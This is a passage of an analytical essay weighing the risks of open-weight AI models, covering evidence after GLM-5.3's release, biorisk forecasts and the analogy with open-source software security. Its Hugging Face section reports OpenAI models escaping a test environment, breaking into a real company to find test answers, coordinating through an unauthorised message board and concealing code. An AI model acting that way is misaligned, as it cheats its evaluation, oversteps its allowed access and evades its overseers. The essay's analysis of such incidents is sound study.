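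Closed models can cause this kind of harm too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok, the closed model built into the social network X, made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. Its owner then restricted the feature for all users, which nobody can do to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, which made new ones harder to find but did not remove copies people had already downloaded.

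This is a strong case for acting against the makers of these images and the sites that distribute the tools. It is a much weaker case for restricting open-weight *language* models, because restricting the next Kimi or GLM would not prevent any of the images in these counts.

### What a quiet month can show

Axios reported that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August and planned to publish its weights two weeks later. In early October, more than a month after the weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He argued that people who warned about open weights had in effect predicted substantial, unprecedented harm, and that this falsifiable prediction looked likely to fail. He expected cyber incidents to increase, but gradually.

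Lambert is right that silence counts against the warnings. How much it counts depends on how likely silence would be if the warnings were true. Suppose a reader begins with a 50% belief that the release has caused a large rise in harm. If it has, there is a 60% chance that nobody would have publicly traced any serious harm to the model after a month. If it has not, the chance of silence is 95%, with the other 5% allowing for false alarms. After a silent month, the probability of a large rise is

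**(0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39%**

The reader should be somewhat less worried, but a fall from 50% to 39% would rarely change a policy.

The 60% figure assumes that harm becomes visible only if attackers have started using the model, victims notice and disclose the attacks, and investigators identify the model. If the chances of these are 80%, 70% and 70%, harm becomes visible 39% of the time, which leaves a 61% chance that no harm is recorded. The table varies these invented figures but keeps the chance of no recorded harm at 95% when there is no rise in harm.

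| Time since release | Attackers have started | Victims disclose | Investigators identify the model | Silence despite a large rise | Probability of a large rise after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 80% | 70% | 70% | 61% | 39% |
| One month | 80% | 70% | 20% | 89% | 48% |
| Six months | 95% | 90% | 20% | 83% | 47% |
| Six months | 95% | 90% | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Six months | 95% | 90% | 90% | 23% | 20% |

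Waiting for incident reports helps only when investigators can usually identify the model involved. When attribution is poor, six months without a recorded incident are hardly more informative than one month. In the Taiwan case, Dream had the attackers' own files and still did not name the model.

A defender of Lambert could reply that a *large* rise in harm means many attacks, and that investigators would need to trace only one. If there were 50 serious attacks and each had an independent 5% chance of being traced, the chance of tracing none would be only 8%, and the probability of a large rise would fall to about 7%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because if investigators have no reliable way to tell which model an attacker used, they will probably fail in most of the 50 cases for the same reason.

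### Black October

Later that month, a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, including one in the coding platform GitLab, became known as "Black October". On 30 October Lambert reconsidered his argument. He noted reports that security teams were under strain and that thieves had apparently stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, though he thought the crypto industry was a poor indicator because it had such a long history of thefts. He had said the world would have been "fine" with an open-weight Mythos, and he acknowledged that this understated the turbulence for anyone not already expecting it, but he largely kept his view.

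That small revision is defensible. A disclosure records that someone found a flaw and reported it, often so that the software's maker could fix it. Better AI tools would lead to many more disclosures even if criminals never used the tools. Suppose a surge in disclosures is 80% likely if harm has risen a lot and 60% likely if it has not. Seeing a surge would then raise the reader's probability of a large rise in harm from 39% to only about 46%. Researchers also use closed models to look for flaws, so the number of disclosures doesn't show how much GLM-5.3 contributed.

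How much a month without recorded harm shows also depends on which warning Lambert is testing. He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. Such a month is some evidence against that warning. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such models "could be severe" but gave no date, so no particular month could prove it wrong. In September Fasano and colleagues claimed instead that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to attackers. Tests of the model can support that claim before anyone has used it in an attack.

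A fairer test would have both sides agree in advance on a measure, an effect size and a date. They might check whether insured losses from ransomware were 50% above their earlier trend six months after an open model's release. This would avoid the attribution problem, because insurers pay out regardless of which model the attacker used. Confounding would return, since closed developers also release stronger models in any six months, but losses that stayed on trend would be far more reassuring than an absence of headlines.

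### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a rare case in which the models responsible are now publicly known. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that AI agents had carried out the attack, but the company did not yet know which model powered them. It could not tell whether the attacker had bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight model.

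Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken into Hugging Face. During an internal test of their hacking ability, the models had escaped the test environment and gone looking for the answers to the test. The two companies established the connection by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on rented machines, no developer would have had matching records.

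OpenAI had records but did not act on them in time. A monitoring tool had alerted it to suspicious activity in the same kind of test on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, so the public account has had some outside checking.

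Supporters of open weights cite Hugging Face's investigation more than any other part of the incident. Its staff first sent the attack logs to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the logs had to leave the company. The model helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), credits open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, with helping to decipher most of the agents' concealed code.

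The headline of *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) overstates GLM-5.2's role by crediting it with stopping the attack. Hugging Face credited it with the analysis, and said that a separate monitoring system, which also used AI, had raised the alarm. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", even though it distributes open models and had a commercial reason to draw a stronger conclusion.

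This single case disproves the claim that safeguards on closed models never hinder honest users, and it shows that an open-weight model can do work that closed models refuse. It does not show how often defenders meet such refusals, or whether they need open weights to get around them. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams wider access to its models. If a programme like that had already been in place and had worked quickly, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2 for the analysis, though it would still have had to send its logs to someone else. Hugging Face also had the hardware and skill to run a large model at short notice, which a hospital or small business may not.

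Wei argues more broadly that closed models are not inherently safer. The intrusion shows that a closed developer can lose control of its own model, but it is weak evidence about the closed models that customers use, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

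People who want limits can cite the same facts. Models without their usual safeguards broke into a real company that was defending itself, which answers the objection that hacking tests are artificial. Anyone who removed the refusals from an equally capable open model would have what OpenAI had in its test environment. However, the model that did most of the hacking was an unreleased prototype, and nobody has shown that an open-weight model could have done the same. The damage was also small. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently related to the test they were trying to cheat on.

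Researchers could turn the anecdote into a rate by asking a few hundred incident-response teams to record each time a closed model refused to help, how long the refusal delayed them, and what they used instead. These records would measure one of the benefits of open weights that advocates cite most often, and show how much of it vetted access to closed models could provide.

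## Expert forecasts and comparisons with open-source software

Some dangers have caused few or no incidents, so people on both sides rely on expert forecasts or on the history of open-source software.

### A forecast of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The institute then described 13 abilities that AI might have by early 2026 and asked for a new estimate under each. The median expert estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory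 experiments.

The study's other well-known figure, a 0.4% risk with safeguards, comes from a different scenario, in which forecasters assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. Their median risk estimate under that assumption was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that three measures were in place: a rule that the most advanced models must be closed, protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and a legal duty on companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

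TIME mentions only the 1.5% scenario before giving the 0.4% figure, so its readers would think the package achieved more than the forecasters said. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary omits closed weights from the package in its key findings and includes them only in a later paragraph.

AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk in this scenario and the package removes 0.85, so *s* in the rule for restricting is about 0.9. That is high, but it applies to the package as a whole. The table gives two invented sets of answers that would each produce the published result.

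| Measures in force | First set of answers | Second set of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| DNA screening | 0.45% | 1.15% |
| DNA screening and jailbreak protections | 0.42% | 1.1% |
| DNA screening, jailbreak protections and closed weights | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Closed weights lower the risk by 0.02 points in the first set and by 0.7 points in the second. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if capable open-weight models answer freely, which is why the larger effect is possible. But DNA screening can catch a suspicious order whichever model the customer used. To isolate the effect of closed weights, a survey would have to ask for the estimates in the last two rows.

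The 0.4% figure is also conditional on the rule on closed weights being in place. A real rule might not bind Chinese developers and could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, so it would probably achieve less.

### After AI passed the test

By April 2025, a few months after the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". However, the experts had answered a hypothetical question, and most did not expect AI to match top virologists on the test until after 2030.

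An estimate of this kind also mixes cause with evidence. Someone told in January 2025 that AI would match virologists within about a year might raise their forecast because good laboratory advice is dangerous, but also because they would infer that AI in general was advancing faster than expected.

A later survey suggests that expert opinion did not settle at 1.5%. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters alongside the Active Site laboratory trial, after o3 had passed the virology test, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3%. These forecasters were not the ones surveyed earlier, and their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. It covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so part of the 0.3% is unrelated to AI misuse. Even so, if passing the test had raised the risk as much as the first group expected, the second group's answer should have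 been closer to 1.5%. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a better check.

When 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, which raised their median from 0.3% to 0.7%. This hypothetical fivefold gain in hands-on laboratory work roughly doubled their estimate, while a strong score on a troubleshooting test had multiplied the earlier group's estimate by five. The two responses are hard to reconcile, because laboratory success is closer to the actual danger than a test score is.

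### How far the answers spread

The medians don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. Among Parry's 77 forecasters, a quarter put the annual risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. Those figures correspond to one such outbreak every 20,000 years and one every century.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the narrower risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The central estimate is 0.15% a year at present and 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%, so the first includes the central estimate for the second scenario. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement with the institute's study is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Righetti co-wrote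 that study and the institute helped run this survey. The rise from 0.15% to 1.0% also reflects more capable AI without further safeguards, so it does not measure the risk that open weights add.

It will take a long time to find out which estimates are right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the true risk were 0.3% a year, and still 86% if it were 1.5%.

### What forecasters get wrong

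Researchers can score forecasters on questions whose answers are now known, and the scores on AI progress are poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

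A newer survey became outdated even faster. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for forecasts of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The same kinds of forecaster who underestimated AI's performance on tests overestimated how much it would help novices in the Active Site trial. Correcting the underestimate would raise estimates of biological risk and correcting the overestimate would lower them, but nobody knows which correction should be larger.

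It isn't clear whom a government should ask instead. Superforecasters came closest to the trial's result and virologists were furthest from it, but AI's progress had surprised the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than it surprised the experts. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions in that tournament did not correlate with their views on long-term risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked about AI disasters more broadly in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The published highlights compare fast and slow AI progress but don't estimate the risk with and without open weights. Adding that question to the next round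 would take little extra work, though the answers would be as uncertain as the other forecasts.

### The many-readers argument

Open-source software at least has a history that researchers can examine. The July letter's comparison with it rests on the idea that the more people read a program, the sooner one of them notices each fault. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Anderson quotes the programmer Eric Raymond's version, "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow". *Increased security through open source* (2008) adds that outsiders can judge for themselves how exposed a system is and fix it more easily, and that programmers take more care over code that others will see.

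The argument that open code is safer because anyone can inspect it depends on people actually doing so. A flaw called Heartbleed remained in OpenSSL, open-source encryption software that much of the web relied on, for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. A 2024 case supports the argument better. An engineer investigating slow logins discovered that someone had planted a backdoor in a compression tool called XZ Utils. He could trace the cause himself because the code was open, and he found the backdoor within weeks of the first release that contained it.

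### Why openness might help both sides equally

Attackers can also read open code. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under assumptions he considered reasonable, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

Testers find the obvious flaws first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer. After *t* hours of testing and fixing, the chance that one more hour of testing exposes a flaw is roughly

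**K ÷ t**

where K depends on the quality of the original code, and a lower K means better code. Suppose K is 1 and people working for the defence have tested a program for 10,000 hours. An attacker's next hour then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way in.

Now suppose the company hides the source code, which makes flaws five times harder to find. If this hindered only the attacker, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw in an hour would fall to 1 in 50,000. But it also hinders friendly testers, who in 10,000 hours now find only as many flaws as they would have found in 2,000 hours with the code. Because more flaws remain, someone who could read the code would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding one in an hour. The attacker can't read it and searches at a fifth of that speed, so the attacker's chance is 1 in 10,000, the same as before the code was hidden.

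Anderson argues that a large product may have tens of thousands of outside testers, whose efforts soon outweigh those of the company's own staff. This would offset the advantage that closed software should get from staff being able to read code that is hidden from outsiders.

The result assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as anyone finds it. Anderson expected real systems to break these assumptions and wanted the theorem to direct attention to where they fail. IBM, for instance, used to fix a fault in its mainframe software only when customers reported it for the eighth time. Flaws can also be related. In late 2000, researchers published the first attacks on the processors that protect cash-machine PINs, and other people soon found many more.

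### What studies of software found

Data from real software fit Anderson's rough balance better than a clear advantage for openness. *Security of Open Source and Closed Source Software* (Schryen, 2009) compared the published flaws of 17 widely used packages. Flaws were disclosed more often in open-source software in half of the cases, and there was no difference in the others. The flaws were about equally severe. The count alone doesn't show whether disclosures were more frequent because more readers were finding flaws or because the code had more flaws to find.

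*Is open source security a myth*, which also covers 17 packages, found no significant difference between open- and closed-source software in how vendors disclosed or patched flaws. In *A comprehensive and comparative analysis of the patching behavior*, Schryen concluded that patching depended on each vendor's policy, not on whether the vendor developed software openly. With so few packages, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

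None of these comparisons counts break-ins. Anderson observed that most network attacks of the time used flaws that already had a patch, so how quickly people installed updates may have mattered more than who could read the code. He also cited work by Eric Rescorla, who found that discovering flaws hardly reduced the number left to find. If so, people reading the code can report many bugs without making the program much safer. The evidence is a fair answer to the claim that openness makes software insecure, but it doesn't show that openness makes software more secure.

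### Do weights behave like code?

The comparison with open-source software would apply to AI models only if outsiders could read the weights, fixes reached the people who run the models, and a developer's inability to withdraw a release mattered as little as it does for software.

Weights are much harder to read than code, although interpretability researchers are trying to work out what a model's computations represent. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can often see what is wrong and how to correct it, but someone who finds that a model gives dangerous answers usually has to retrain it without knowing exactly which weights caused the problem or what else retraining will change.

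The comparison with open-source software is weakest on whether users will install fixes. A flaw in a web browser endangers its user, who therefore has a reason to update. A criminal who uses an AI model to attack someone else benefits from the flaw, so they don't have that reason to update.

| Flaw in a released model | Who is harmed | Would the person running it want a fix? |
|---|---|---|
| It writes insecure code | The user and the user's customers | Yes |
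| Someone planted a hidden trigger during its training | The user and the user's customers | Yes |
| Simple rewording gets past its refusals | Other people | An honest user might; a criminal would not |
| It can build working exploits | Other people | A criminal would not, and a security tester might not either |

The software comparison works fairly well for the first two flaws, although users still have to hear about the fix and install it. This is difficult even for software. *Vulnerability management in Linux distributions* (2023) describes how a single fix may need several organisations to coordinate. Companies that host open models can at least replace a faulty version for all their customers at once.

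Anderson's balance does not hold for the last two. Suppose a developer tests a model for 10,000 hours before release and outsiders add 90,000 hours afterwards. If every copy received the resulting fixes, the chance of finding a new flaw in an hour would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. A criminal's private copy does not receive them, so the chance there stays at 1 in 10,000, and the criminal can also use the flaws that outsiders publish.

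Open-source software has prospered even though published source code, like published model weights, cannot be withdrawn. But an outdated program puts its own user at risk, which eventually gives the user a reason to abandon it, whereas an old model remains as useful to a criminal as when it was downloaded. Developers can withdraw a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that in April 2025 outside evaluators found an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm, and OpenAI returned to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The GPT-4o case also shows that outsiders can find a serious fault without having the weights.

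### The best reply from defenders of openness

Defenders of openness can concede all of this and argue that outside scrutiny makes the *next* model safer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Researchers with their own copy of a model don't need permission to study it, can examine its internals, and can be sure that the developer hasn't changed it between experiments. A closed developer can choose who gets such access, and may give it to its harshest critics last. A model's refusals can also obstruct outside testers, as SaferAI found when it could not finish measuring the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.7.

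Some of this research also covers protections that would survive a model's release. Several teams have greatly reduced what models know about biological threats by filtering their training data. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering does not always work, and enough further training can undo any safeguard. But filtering lowers K in Anderson's formula, the weakness present at the start, which developers can still improve when later fixes won't reach everyone.

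This is a good reason to give researchers open models to study, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable model immediately, because much of the work can use smaller or older models. Some of it does need large, recent models, since a safeguard that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Vetted access to a closed model's weights could meet part of that need if researchers could publish their findings without the developer's approval.

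### The GPT-2 alarm

People who doubt today's warnings often point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions and then the full weights in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, groups the episode with the alarm over GPT-4 in 2023 and says both waves of fear "came and went".

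The alarm over GPT-2 was probably false. Delaying the full release may have helped people prepare, but the delay lasted only nine months, and no disaster followed the release.

Even so, one false alarm is weak evidence about the next. Suppose every warning about a new model has the same chance of being right, and a reader starts with no idea what that chance is. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates it as

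**(warnings that proved right + 1) ÷ (all warnings + 2)**

The next warning has a one in three chance of being right after one false alarm and a one in four chance after two, and few governments would ignore even a one in four chance of serious harm.

The warnings also concern very different capabilities. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs, but GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, so the harmlessness of GPT-2 is weak evidence about GLM-5.3. Lambert accepts much of this. He thinks disinformation had other bottlenecks besides writing, and he calls the threat to computer systems "far more tangible" than the earlier fears about GPT-4. He also considers open image generators well past a red line because of sexual deepfakes. Counting that danger as a warning that proved right, alongside the two false alarms, raises the estimated chance that the next warning proves right from 25% to 40%. Conclusions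 drawn from past warnings therefore depend heavily on which ones a writer includes.
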